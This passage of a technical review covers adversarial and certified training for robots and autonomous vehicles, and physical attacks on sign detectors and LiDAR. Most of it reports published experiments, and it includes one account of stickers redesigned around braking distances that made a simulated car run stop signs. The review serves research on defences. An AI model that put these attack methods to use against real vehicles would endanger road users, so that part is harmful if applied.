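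To build the gesture network, Lechner and colleagues retrained the last few layers of an ImageNet-pretrained classifier on 1,825 images. They trained three versions, using FGSM with perturbation budgets of 0 (standard training), 1 and 2 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. They ran the robot through seven scenarios, including direct sunlight and an operator in a surgical mask, and counted the misread gestures that wrongly switched it on or off.

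| Training budget ε | Accuracy on attacked training images | Accuracy on clean validation images | Misread gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1 | 52.0% | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 | 32.5% | 71.9% | 18 |

With a budget of 1, the network lost 5.6 points of validation accuracy with no visible effect on the robot, although a test with two errors on each side could easily miss a modest difference. With a budget of 2, the network made errors in all seven scenarios, including four errors in the scenario where the robot was meant to stay idle.

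The network trained with ε = 2 classified 32.5% of attacked images correctly, about what guessing among three gestures would achieve. Always answering "idle" would have done better, since idle images make up about 45% of the collection. So this network lost accuracy without gaining robustness. Lechner and colleagues concluded that current methods could not make an image classifier usefully robust in robot learning. A narrower explanation is that they had frozen most of the network, leaving the last few layers little room to learn robust features. Their later experiments, which retrained every layer, went much better.

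### A rule against driving into things

For the LiDAR network, Lechner and colleagues wanted to enforce a safety rule: never drive forward when something is directly ahead. They used a generalisation of adversarial training that they call safety-domain training. Ordinary adversarial training considers small changes around each training example. Safety-domain training considers any set of inputs Dⱼ that the designer chooses, together with an acceptable answer zⱼ:

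minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) + λ (1/k) Σⱼ [ max over x in Dⱼ of L(f(x; θ), zⱼ) ]

The first term is the standard training objective. The second, weighted by λ, penalises the worst error in each of the k safety domains.

Each domain was a box of possible scans. At safety level 1, three neighbouring rays read at most 20 cm and every other ray read anything up to 3 m. The 240 boxes covered the directions in front of the robot, and in each the only acceptable commands were to stay or go backward. Level 2 applied the same rule when a single ray read at most 20 cm, and level 3 also extended the range of the other rays to 4 m.

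A box with 541 dimensions contains too many scans to test one by one, and a search such as PGD could miss a bad one. Lechner and colleagues therefore used interval bound propagation, a form of certified training that passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0 and 0.2 and b lies between 0 and 3. Its output must then lie between −3 and 0.4. Repeating this for every neuron, layer by layer, gives a range for the score of each command. If the highest possible score for every forward command is below the lowest possible score for an acceptable command, no scan in the box can make the robot drive forward.

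These ranges can be wider than the true ones. If two neurons both carry the value a, their difference is always zero, but the method treats them as independent and computes a range from −0.2 to 0.2. The network therefore has to satisfy a stricter condition than the rule, which can reduce its accuracy.

| Safety level | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|
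| 0 (standard training) | 98.8% | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| 1 | 99.7% | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| 2 | 97.1% | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | 57.3% | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The level 1 network failed to get around some boxes and through a narrow hallway. The level 2 network failed in the same places and also at a gate. Both networks failed only while driving forward, in places where the robot comes close to objects. The difference between seven scenarios and five could easily be due to chance, unlike the difference between seven and none.

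Judging by its accuracy, the level 3 network probably learned to obey the rule by hardly ever driving forward, which would prevent collisions with anything ahead but leave the robot unable to follow anyone. Three of the seven commands are forward commands, and the training data contained all seven in equal numbers. A network that never drives forward could be right at most four times in seven, or 57.1% of the time, which is almost exactly the 57.3% that the level 3 network reached.

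The standard-trained follower also had a serious fault. Lechner and colleagues found an altered scan that made it choose "forward" with a large object 10 cm ahead. The certified networks are proven not to make this mistake on any scan in the boxes, but the guarantee, as defined at levels 1 and 2, does not cover scans in which some other ray reads more than 3 m.

None of the seven scenarios included an attack, so the experiment measured how much certified training worsens performance in ordinary use, but not how often it would prevent a crash. An engineer could also get this guarantee more easily, with a line of ordinary code that blocks forward commands whenever a front ray reads less than 20 cm.

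### Three types of error

Lechner and colleagues argued that adversarial training changes where a robot's errors occur as well as how many there are. They call an answer an error when its loss exceeds a threshold η, and distinguish three types:

- A transient error is a single input with a loss above η, while every other input within a small distance has a loss below η. An example is one misread scan in a run of good ones.
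- A systematic error is a loss above η on every input, such as a robot that always pulls to the left.
- A conditional error is a set of inputs on which the average loss is above η, while the average over all other inputs is below η. A robot that follows well except in narrow hallways has a conditional error.

Ordinary adversarial training covers small neighbourhoods throughout the data, so it was expected to cause transient or systematic errors. Large safety domains in one region should instead cause conditional errors near that region. The robot's behaviour roughly fits these expectations. The gesture network made mistakes in all seven scenarios, while the LiDAR network failed only when driving forward.

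They also proved a theorem. Suppose training continues until the worst loss in any safety domain is at most δ. Then:

E[ L | x inside the safety domains ] ≤ E[ L | x outside them ]

The proof first shows that the loss inside the domains is at most δ, because training would not have stopped otherwise. It then shows that the expected loss outside them is at least δ, using Lechner and colleagues' assumptions that the training loss is at least δ and that the loss on new data is at least as high as the training loss. They also assume that the domains are bounded and that no training example contradicts the label of a domain that contains it.

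The theorem's conclusion is thus very close to its assumptions. It also compares the same network on two regions of input, but showing that adversarial training does harm requires comparing that network with its standard-trained twin. A network that outperformed its twin everywhere, but by the most inside the domains, would still satisfy the theorem.

Lechner and colleagues further argue that any additional errors the twin makes occur near the edges of the safety domains. (The inequality in their paper is the reverse of this claim, since it puts these errors at least a distance K away from the domains.) This argument also assumes that the loss on an example does not depend on examples more than K away, and that retraining a network leaves its expected loss about the same.

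Neither assumption is safe for neural networks. A network uses the same weights for all its inputs, so training on one region can change its outputs for inputs far from that region. Results can also vary a lot between training runs. When Lechner and colleagues trained certified LiDAR networks with five random seeds in their 2022 follow-up, one design averaged 65.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 10.7 points. The three definitions help describe what a robot does wrong, but the evidence that certified training harmed this robot comes from the scenarios, not the theorem.

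### Why accuracy does not measure safe driving

Two networks with the same accuracy can drive very differently, depending on how their errors are distributed over time. A car that points slightly away from the direction of the road drifts sideways:

drift = speed × time × sin(heading error)

At 20 m/s, a heading error of 1° moves the car about 3.5 cm off course if it lasts 0.1 s and about 35 cm if it lasts 1 s. Suppose a network produces ten outputs a second and is 90% accurate, with each wrong output off by 1°. At that same accuracy, the car stays within a few centimetres of its course if a correction follows each wrong output, but drifts by about 35 cm if ten wrong outputs come in a row.

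Some errors grow faster than this. The driving network in the 2022 study predicts the curvature of the road, and a car that follows the wrong curvature turns further from the right heading over time. For small angles, the car drifts sideways by about ½ × curvature error × speed² × time². If the network predicts a bend with a radius of 1 km on a straight road, the curvature error is 0.001 per metre. At 20 m/s, the car drifts 2 mm in 0.1 s and 20 cm in 1 s.

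A car that has drifted also sees the road from an angle that may be missing from its training data, which makes the next error more likely. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) discuss this problem in *RobustVLA*, a study of robot arms. If a controller learns only from fixed recordings, a single mistake can take it into unfamiliar situations, and its errors can then grow with the square of the task's length. The errors grow only in proportion to the length if the controller can practise in the environment and learn to correct itself.

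Engineers therefore distinguish between open-loop tests, which compare a network's outputs with a recording of a good driver, and closed-loop tests, in which the outputs move a real or simulated vehicle. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on driving systems, calls open-loop tests insufficient for this reason.

### Driving in familiar and unfamiliar conditions

The 2022 follow-up by Lechner and colleagues includes a much larger closed-loop comparison. They tested 456 models on three tasks to find out whether newer techniques had made adversarial training suitable for robots. The techniques were larger networks, vision transformers, smoother activation functions, more careful training settings and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). A vision transformer divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another. AWP perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training,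 so that the trained network's performance depends less on the exact value of each weight.

For the driving task, a person drove a car around a test track in summer and winter while a camera recorded the road. The networks learned from images of 160 × 48 pixels. Lechner and colleagues trained each design with budgets from 0 to 8, using a version of FGSM that takes several smaller steps. Each network then steered a car in VISTA, a simulator built from recorded driving data. They tested every combination of model and budget in 400 drives, 100 each in summer, winter, autumn and night conditions. The training data included no autumn or night conditions. A drive counted as a crash if the car left the road.

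Most of the standard-trained networks completed all 200 summer and winter drives without a crash. At the larger training budgets, no network could drive safely even in these familiar conditions. An enlarged network with 7.7 million weights and a vision transformer with 2.0 million performed somewhat better at large budgets than the basic network, which had 440,000. A stronger penalty on large weights helped only at small budgets. Smoother activation functions, which earlier researchers had recommended based on image tests, made the driving worse.

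No adversarially trained network could handle autumn or night conditions, and performance fell especially sharply in autumn. Networks with standard training drove best overall across the four conditions.

This is the strongest evidence of harm from either study, because it compares adversarially trained networks with their standard-trained counterparts in a closed loop and in conditions absent from their training. The toy classifier failed in fog because it had discarded the weak features it then needed, and the same may have happened here, though Lechner and colleagues did not test this explanation. The simulated drives also involved no attacker, so they don't show which network would crash less often under attack.

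### Larger networks and the gesture camera

In the 2022 study, adversarial training did best on the gesture task, which used still images. This time Lechner and colleagues retrained all the layers of each network and collected 459 new images to represent real use of the robot. The table gives accuracy on these new images and robust accuracy on the validation images under an attack with ε = 8, both averaged over five random seeds. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and the two ViT models are vision transformers.

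| Network and training | Robust accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| ResNet-50, ε = 4 | 77.0% | 68.6% |
| ViT-Small, standard | 0.8% | 94.1% |
| ViT-Large, standard | 20.8% | 85.9% |
| ViT-Large, ε = 8 | 58.0% | 47.2% |
| ViT-Large, ε = 8 with AWP | 89.7% | 88.9% |

With AWP, the adversarially trained ViT-Large did better on both measures than the same model with standard training. Its test accuracy was three points higher, a difference of about one standard deviation that may be chance, but adversarial training evidently did not reduce this model's accuracy much.

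An engineer who didn't care about attacks would instead choose the standard-trained ViT-Small, and the loss relative to that network is 5.2 points. On average accuracy alone, that loss would be worth accepting if attackers altered more than about 6% of the images, though this estimate is rough because the two accuracies come from different sets of images. Lechner and colleagues also judged from the physical robot that the gesture network needs more than 90% accuracy to be acceptable, and the robust ViT-Large falls just short of that.

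These figures do not fit the statement in their abstract that the loss of ordinary accuracy outweighs the improved robustness "by an order of magnitude". ResNet-50 with ε = 4 lost 24.9 points of test accuracy but gained 74.7 points of robust accuracy. The statement makes more sense as they put it elsewhere in the paper, where they compare the accuracy lost to adversarial training with the few points that the newer techniques recover.

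Some of the robust accuracies are also misleading. Several networks trained with large budgets scored between 41% and 42% on the test images and about 44% under attack. Always answering "idle" would score 41.4% on the test images and about 45% on the original collection, so these networks had probably stopped distinguishing the gestures. A network that gives the same answer to every image is very hard to attack, but its robust accuracy is worthless. Training had produced a similar result in the LiDAR network that hardly ever drove forward.

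Still larger networks might avoid the performance loss from adversarial training. Lechner and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a network needs at least n × d weights to fit n examples of d numbers each smoothly, whereas about n are enough to fit them at all. The gesture task has about 1,830 training images with 196,608 numbers each, so a network would need roughly 360 million weights to fit them smoothly. ViT-Large's good result is consistent with this, since it comes close with 304 million weights, while the next largest network they tried has 86 million.

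The LiDAR task does not follow the same pattern. It has 2,705 training scans of 541 numbers each, so in theory about 1.5 million weights should be enough. Lechner and colleagues trained certified followers with up to 5.7 million weights. At safety level 1, the largest reached 78.7% validation accuracy, compared with 85.2% after standard training. None of the certified networks reached the 80% that the researchers considered necessary on the physical robot. At level 3, accuracy stayed between 51% and 54% regardless of network size. The theoretical figure was too low, which is not surprising because the safety domains are far bigger than small neighbourhoods around training examples and interval bounds are loose.

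### Networks that drive from camera to steering

The driving network of Lechner and colleagues estimates only the curvature of the road. More recent end-to-end driving networks, such as UniAD and VAD, use several camera views to detect other road users, predict their movements and plan a path, and all these stages are trained together. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the first attempt to train such networks adversarially. Its method, MA²T, adds harmful noise to both the images and the signals passed between stages, and adjusts how much each stage's error counts during training.

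They first ran an open-loop test on recorded drives, measuring how far the planned path strayed from the human driver's over the next three seconds. The table gives the average error for VAD in metres. The middle column averages results for four conventional versions of adversarial training, one with FGSM and three with PGD. AutoAttack is a standard suite of strong attacks.

| Condition | Standard training | Conventional adversarial training | MA²T |
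|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.73 | 1.24 | 1.08 |
| FGSM | 0.96 | 1.34 | 0.94 |
| PGD (ℓ∞) | 0.93 | 1.30 | 0.89 |
| AutoAttack | 1.35 | 1.43 | 1.24 |

Conventional adversarial training made VAD worse both on clean images and under attack. Zhang and colleagues tried six attacks on each of the four versions, and the network with standard training had a lower error in 23 of the 24 cases. Conventional adversarial training did help UniAD against the stronger attacks. UniAD's average error under AutoAttack fell from 2.55 m to 2.42 m, but its error on clean images rose from 1.08 m to 1.42 m. MA²T did better on both networks, though VAD's error on clean images was still almost 50% higher than with standard training.

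These attacks may have been weak. With the same budget, PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM, but it did slightly less to the standard-trained VAD. The training was also short, with only three epochs for UniAD because each took a day.

Zhang and colleagues then ran a closed-loop test in the CARLA driving simulator, adding a fixed pattern of noise to the images. The attack lowered UniAD's driving score from 39.42 to 37.91, and MA²T raised the score under attack to 38.86. For VAD, the attack lowered the score from 37.72 to 25.64. They report VAD's score under attack with MA²T as 35.39 in their table but 26.87 in their text, and the lower figure would make the benefit very small.

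They do not report how the adversarially trained networks score when there is no attack. Lechner and colleagues' objection depends on that score, so the experiment cannot be used to answer it.

Later closed-loop tests have mostly measured how vulnerable existing driving networks are. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) ran UniAD and VAD with their released weights through more than 500 segments based on real traffic, in which other vehicles cut in or braked suddenly, and found that both performed markedly worse. *AD²* compares driving systems under attack with the same systems in normal conditions. Neither comparison shows whether adversarial training would have helped. The 2022 conclusion about cars therefore still stands, but partly because nobody has published an experiment that could overturn it.

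### Robot arms that follow written instructions

More recent evidence concerns vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and produce a robot arm's movements. They build on large models already trained on images and text. Researchers often test them in LIBERO, a closed-loop simulation of household-style tasks.

Standard-trained models are not a strong baseline here. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LIBERO-Plus* that success rates could fall from 95% to below 30% after modest changes, such as a different camera angle or starting position for the robot arm. The models coped well with reworded instructions, but largely because they tended to ignore instructions, so this robustness is not useful either.

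Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) tested adversarial training against visible patches in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their attack places a square patch over about 5% of the image and chooses its colours so that the visual encoder, the part of the model that processes images, represents the scene as differently as possible from the clean scene. The defence retrains only this encoder. With E₀ as the original encoder, E as the new one, v as a clean image and v′ as the same image with a patch, it minimises:

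½ ‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + ½ ‖E(v′) − E₀(v)‖²

The first half keeps the encoder's output on clean images compatible with the rest of the model. The second half makes the encoder's output on patched images match its output on clean ones. During training, the search for a damaging patch restarts from random colours every 1,000 iterations so that the encoder does not overfit to one patch.

Xu and colleagues applied this to OpenVLA, a publicly available model, and ran each of the 40 tasks 50 times, with three random seeds. Before the defence, the model failed in at least 92% of runs under every optimised patch attack. The table gives failure rates. UADA, an attack from other researchers that the defence did not use in training, uses the whole model and chooses patches that make the arm's movements as wrong as possible.

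| Tasks | Clean, original model | Clean, after defence | Training attack, after defence | UADA, after defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.1% | 17.9% | 39.4% | 65.4% |
| Object | 12.0% | 17.3% | 58.6% | 58.8% |
| Goal | 26.9% | 22.8% | 73.9% | 91.6% |
| Long | 48.1% | 49.0% | 91.2% | 97.4% |

The defended model's success rate on clean images was only about one and a half points lower on average, and it improved on the Goal tasks. The protection was much weaker, since it depended on the attack and nearly disappeared on long tasks. Under the training attack, the model kept about three quarters of its clean success rate on the Spatial tasks but only about a sixth on the Long tasks. An arm that has to complete many movements in sequence has more chances to make a mistake it can't recover from.

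Guo and colleagues report the best overall result for adversarial training on these models. They used PGD to find the small changes to the demonstrated movements that most increased the model's error, and trained the model to be robust to them. They also altered its images and instructions during training, and an algorithm repeatedly selected the most harmful kinds of disturbance. A separate term in the objective preserved the model's behaviour on undisturbed data.

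Applying this to a model called π₀ raised its average success rate over 17 kinds of disturbance from 62.6% to 76.6%. Success without disturbances hardly changed, at 95.5% compared with 96.0%. Training on randomly chosen disturbances instead gave an average of 61.8%, so the search for harmful ones seems to have been important. On a real arm, with only 25 demonstrations for each task, the method's success rate under disturbances was 65.6 points higher than π₀'s. With 100 demonstrations of one task, the difference was 30 points.

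Clarysse and colleagues found that adversarial training can do harm when data is scarce, but that harm came from attacks that hid part of the object. Most of the disturbances here leave the object visible, so these results do not necessarily contradict theirs.

The main limitation is that Guo and colleagues did not test attacks designed against the trained model. They tested noise, blur, dead pixels, altered wording and similar problems, many of them of the same kinds used in training. The success rate with dead pixels rose from 20.8% to 93.8%, but the rate with external forces, which were not part of the training, rose only from 37.1% to 40.8%. The rate with instructions written to confuse the model rose by one point.

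Physical attacks remain difficult to defend against. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) adversarially trained visual encoders on some tasks, combined the resulting weight changes, and added them to models for other tasks without further adversarial training. When they tested a real robot arm against printed patches, the arm's average success rate rose from 20.3% to 45.8%. They tested both fixed and adaptive attacks and acknowledge that the method does not protect against all of them.

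These results weaken the main objection to adversarial training for robots in 2021 and 2022, which was that it ruined ordinary performance. Xu and Guo's experiments suggest that this loss can now be very small on robot arms, probably because the models are larger and the training explicitly preserves their clean behaviour. Results with ViT-Large had already suggested this. For walking robots, *Keep on Going* (2025) reports that selective adversarial training improved simulated humanoids. The remaining objection for robot arms is that the protection is incomplete, particularly on long tasks and against attacks not used in training.

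*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes an alternative to adversarial training, a detector that checks whether the camera image agrees with the robot arm's position sensors and intervenes when it does not. Under one patch attack, OpenVLA's success rate on the four groups of LIBERO tasks was between 0% and 7% without this defence and between 42% and 73% with it. When there was no attack, the defence changed the success rate by no more than three percentage points.

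## Vehicle cameras and LiDAR under physical attack

An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can alter the sign, the light falling on it, or the laser pulses that reach a LiDAR sensor, but usually can't edit the image inside the car's computer. The alteration has to keep working as the car approaches. Most adversarial training prepares a network for slight changes to every pixel, which is a poor model of any of these attacks.

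### What a physical attacker can change

A sticker can completely change one area of an image while leaving most of it alone. Suppose a sign fills an image of 32 × 32 pixels. Noise limited to 16 per pixel, on the 0 to 255 scale, can change all 1,024 pixels, for a total change of up to 16,384. A sticker of 7 × 7 pixels covers only 49 of them but can change each by up to 255, for a total of up to 12,495. These totals are of the same order, but the sticker can change a single pixel by almost 16 times the noise limit, so training a network against the noise does not expose it to changes this large.

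A sticker's printed pattern has to work from a range of distances and angles, whereas an attacker with access to the image could compute new pixel noise for every frame. An object's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so a 36-inch sign that is 100 pixels wide at 10 m is 25 pixels wide at 40 m. A 10-inch sticker on it shrinks from 28 pixels to 7, and the finer parts of its pattern disappear. From 60° to one side, the sign and sticker both look half as wide.

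A projector can only add light, so it can brighten the red of a stop sign but can't darken the white letters. Daylight makes the added light harder to see. A LiDAR sensor turns each distance reading into a point in space, and the set of points is called a point cloud. An attacker's laser pulse can cause a false return, which creates a point where there is nothing and changes one distance reading by many metres.

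| Attack | What changes | Size of the change | Limits from angle and distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | Every pixel | Up to a small ε | None, if the attacker recomputes it for each image |
| Sticker | Part of one object | Any printable colour | One pattern must work from every position; detail fades with distance |
| Projected light | The lit part of a surface | Brighter only | Weakens with the projector's distance and in sunlight |
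| False LiDAR return | Some of the points | Up to many metres | The attacker's pulses must reach a moving sensor |

### Training on pixel noise, testing on stickers

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) measured how well training against pixel noise protects a network from stickers. They trained a small network on 3,509 images of 16 types of American road sign, then attacked 40 stop signs with a group of small rectangular stickers. They added the stickers digitally, which favours the attacker because printing and awkward viewing angles don't degrade the pattern.

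The table shows the best version of each kind of training tested, under the longest attack used. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the model's most common prediction.

| Training | All signs, unaltered | Stop signs, unaltered | Stop signs with stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.7% | 100% | 25% |
| Pixel noise (ε = 16) | 97.0% | 97.5% | 42.5% |
| Randomised smoothing | 98.2% | 100% | 62.5% |
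| Rectangles | 92.5% | 100% | 90.5% |

Under physical attack, a network trained against pixel noise classified 7 more of 40 signs correctly than one with standard training. This training worked well against the pixel noise it was designed for. Under 20-step PGD with a budget of 16, the same kind of network classified 54.0% of all signs correctly, compared with 5.1% after standard training.

The last row is Wu and colleagues' method, which is adversarial training with a different inner attack. For each training image, the method searches for the position where a plain grey rectangle most disrupts classification, then fills the rectangle with the most disruptive pattern it can find. The rectangles covered about 5% of a sign image. The stickers in the test had a different layout, so the protection carried over to a shape not used in training. The method lowered accuracy on unaltered signs by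 6.2 points. A version with a quicker search for the rectangle's position lowered it by 2.9 points and gave 84% accuracy on signs with stickers.

Their face-recognition experiment showed the harm more clearly. A network had to tell ten people apart while a square patch covered part of the picture.

| Share of image under the patch | Standard | Pixel noise (ε = 16) | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
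| 0% | 99.3% | 94.2% | 99.3% |
| 5% | 80.7% | 48.3% | 98.7% |
| 10% | 41.2% | 34.4% | 97.8% |
| 15% | 19.4% | 28.9% | 97.2% |
| 20% | 9.8% | 23.5% | 81.2% |
| 25% | 5.8% | 19.0% | 24.2% |

With a 5% patch, the network trained on pixel noise was 32 points less accurate than the one with standard training. Its lower accuracy on unaltered faces accounts for only about 5 of those points. Wu and colleagues trained eight networks against pixel noise with different settings, and all eight were less accurate than the standard network at this patch size. With patches covering 15% or more, the noise-trained network in the table was more accurate than the standard one, but both were too inaccurate to be of much use.

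The network may have come to rely on one strong feature, as the toy classifier in the first section did, but Wu and colleagues didn't test this. On road signs, training on pixel noise instead raised accuracy with a 5% patch from 75.9% to 86.9%.

Training on rectangles also protects less against larger patches. The training rectangles covered about 10% of a face image, and the protection held against patches covering up to 15%, weakened at 20% and mostly disappeared at 25%. Clarysse and colleagues found that training on masks could do harm when there were few training images. Wu and colleagues had more than 3,000 for each task, so the two results are compatible.

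### Sign detectors and realistic patches

The classifiers in those tests received a picture already cropped to the sign, but a car first has to find the sign in a street scene, using a network called an object detector. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) built *REAP*, a benchmark for attacks on such detectors, from 14,651 signs in real street photographs. They worked out each sign's viewing angle and lighting so that they could draw any patch onto it as it would appear there. To check that the drawings were realistic, they compared them with photographs of 44 pairs of real signs with and without a printed patch.

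They trained three detectors with both standard and adversarial training. The attack used in adversarial training generated a new patch for each sign and placed it in a random position. In the main test, the attacker had full access to the detector but could use only one patch for each of 100 sign types, designed using five sample images. The table shows the percentage of signs that each detector missed or misclassified, with standard training first and adversarial training second.

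| Patch on the sign | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 → 3.1 | 18.5 → 21.0 | 14.1 → 9.4 |
| One, 10 × 10 inches | 15.4 → 3.8 | 33.7 → 22.5 | 32.0 → 1.8 |
| One, 10 × 20 inches | 22.4 → 6.1 | 42.7 → 27.1 | 35.4 → 1.2 |
| Two, 10 × 20 inches | 50.0 → 13.9 | 72.8 → 57.7 | 62.8 → 3.6 |

Adversarial training helped every detector against every patch size, and only YOLOF missed more unaltered signs afterwards. Hingun and colleagues write in their conclusion that the training lowered a combined detection score on unaltered images by about five points, but in their main results that score rose for all three detectors, by 0.2 to 6 points.

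Oddly, after adversarial training, DINO missed 9.4% of unaltered signs but only 1.8% of signs with a small patch. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to the patches. Perhaps it had learned to treat a patch as evidence of a sign, which works in a benchmark where every patch is on a sign. If so, it might also report a sign when someone sticks a patch on a wall, a case the published tests don't cover.

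The attacker designed the test patches against the finished detector, so none was a copy of a training patch. But they were the same kind of object, made with the same family of attack. Hingun and colleagues also tested a stronger attack in a simpler version of the benchmark with 11 classes of sign. When the attacker could design a separate small patch for each individual sign, the success rate rose from 5.1% to 16.0% against the trained Faster R-CNN and from 0.1% to 2.7% against DINO, and it reached 28.2% against YOLOF. Patches designed against other detectors did worse than these tailored ones, which makes gradient masking unlikely. Hingun and colleagues were surprised enough by the results to call their conclusion tentative.

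The tailored attack is at most an upper limit for small patches made in this way, although they describe it as a limit on what any attacker could achieve. In the same simpler benchmark, two large patches fooled the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN on 53.6% of the signs it had previously detected, compared with 82.0% after standard training.

How the test images were rendered affected the results as much as the training did. A small patch fooled the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN 43.9% of the time on artificial signs pasted into street scenes, a common test in earlier research, but 5.1% of the time on the realistic version. Lighting explained more of this gap than viewing angle did. A printed patch on a shaded sign is dim and low in contrast, and leaving this dimming out of the simulation raised attack success by 23 percentage points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. The benchmark therefore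 shows good protection against printed patches of moderate size, but not how well the detectors would resist an attack from a projector, which supplies its own light.

### Classifying LiDAR point clouds

The points in a cloud have no natural order, so a network must produce the same output whatever order they are listed in. PointNet, a widely used design, computes features for each point separately and then combines them in a step called pooling, which uses an operation that ignores order, such as taking the largest value of each feature.

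In *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020) first tested two defences that relied on gradient masking and did not use adversarial training. DUP-Net deletes points unusually far from their neighbours and then fills in the shape. Its accuracy was 84.5% under an attack aimed at the classifier alone, but fell to zero when the attack targeted the whole pipeline. GvG-PointNet++ discards features that seem to point away from the object's centre, and its accuracy also fell to zero once the attack targeted that check.

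Adversarial training gave PointNet some protection, but not much. The attacker could move every coordinate of every point by up to 0.05, on a scale where each shape fits between −1 and 1. For a car 4.5 m long, that would be about 11 cm. With standard training, PointNet was 88.3% accurate on unaltered shapes and close to 1% accurate under a PGD attack within this limit. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 16.1% but lowered accuracy on unaltered shapes to 80.5%.

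Sun and colleagues traced part of the weakness to pooling. The table compares adversarially trained versions of PointNet, including one that uses DeepSym, a pooling step they designed. DeepSym sorts the values of each feature and passes them through several trainable layers.

| Pooling | Unaltered shapes | FGSM (one step) | PGD (200 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 84.6% | 77.6% | 7.5% |
| Maximum | 80.5% | 72.8% | 16.1% |
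| Sum | 76.3% | 44.4% | 25.1% |
| DeepSym | 82.7% | 61.4% | 33.6% |

The network with median pooling looked the most robust under FGSM but was the least robust under PGD. Sun and colleagues found that attacks make slow progress against median pooling, so the seven-step search used in training never found the worst inputs. With maximum pooling, only one of about a thousand points affects each feature, so the network learns nothing from the others. With a 20-step training attack, DeepSym reached 47.0%, 28.5 percentage points more than maximum pooling.

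These shapes came from computer-aided design files, each alone in empty space, while a car's LiDAR records a cluttered road from one side. The attack shifted every point slightly, like pixel noise in three dimensions, but a false return adds a few points far from the real surface. Since training on pixel noise gave uneven protection against stickers, it would be unwise to assume these networks could handle false returns.

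### When a missed sign becomes a missed stop

In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a survey of 237 papers, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri argue that an error in perception rarely stays isolated, because planning and control act on it with little human oversight. In end-to-end steering networks, an error passes straight to the wheels. But many driving systems have other software between the detector and the brakes, and some of it absorbs errors.

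One such component is the tracker. It creates a record of an object after the detector has seen it for several frames in a row, and deletes the record only after the object has been missing for several frames. The car stops for a sign if the sign is on record when the car has to start braking. At speed v and deceleration a, that point is at a distance of

v² / 2a

which at 6 m/s² is about 15 m for a car travelling at 30 mph and 20 m at 35 mph. What the detector misses closer than this hardly matters, because the car has either begun to brake or can no longer stop in time.

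Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether published attacks on stop sign detectors would make a car run the sign. They printed full-size stop signs with attack patterns from earlier research and filmed them beside a real road from 45 m down to 4 m. They measured how often four detectors found the sign at each distance, and fed those rates into a driving simulator with a tracker, planner and controller. None of the five combinations of attack and detector made the car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, although the most effective had a success rate of 71.2% against its detector.

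The 71.2% miss rate is misleading because it averages nine distance bands, and in five of them YOLO v2, an old model, couldn't detect the unaltered sign either. Across the same bands, YOLO v2 missed the unaltered sign an average of 66.4% of the time, so the attack added only about 5 points. Against the newer YOLO v5, an attack raised the miss rate from 26.0% to 41.0%.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to focus on the distances that matter for braking. The table shows the share of frames in which YOLO v5 detected the sign.

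| Distance | Unaltered sign | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 m | 100% | 100% | 95.7% |
| 15–20 m | 100% | 99.7% | 52.8% |
| 20–25 m | 98.7% | 88.2% | 6.6% |
| 25–30 m | 89.4% | 48.4% | 0.3% |
| 30–35 m | 52.3% | 3.9% | 0% |

After this change to the attack, the car ran the sign in every run at 35 mph and in 80% of runs at 30 mph. At 25 mph the car could brake later, and it ran the sign in only 10% of runs even after a further change to the attack. The original attacks had failed partly because their designers had not considered when a car needs to see a sign, a weakness that an informed attacker can correct.

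The original attacks were more harmful than the main result suggests. That result assumed hard braking. With gentler braking of 3.4 m/s², a car travelling at 35 mph needs about 36 m to stop, and the original attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in up to half of the runs, depending on the tracker's settings. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the car would have run an unaltered sign under gentle braking, which matters because YOLO v5 found the unaltered sign in only about a quarter of frames between 35 and 40 m. They also simulated pedestrians wearing a T-shirt with an attack pattern from earlier research. Averaged over three detectors and three speeds, the car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs with the original pattern and about 82% with the redesigned one.

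The simulator also dropped detections at random, independently in each frame. If a detector misses 60% of frames this way, the chance that any given six frames in a row are all misses is under 5%. Real misses tend to cluster because glare or an awkward angle lasts for many frames, and a tracker deletes its record of an object after a run of misses. The simulation may therefore have underestimated the danger.

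None of the detectors in this study had adversarial training. Wang and colleagues left the effect of defences on the whole vehicle to future work.

### Tests on commercial cars

Members of the same group later tested commercially available cars. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), they borrowed or rented four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, from leading brands in the United States. Two could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they designed stickers to fool two public detectors and hoped the stickers would also fool the cars. They counted an attack as successful if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

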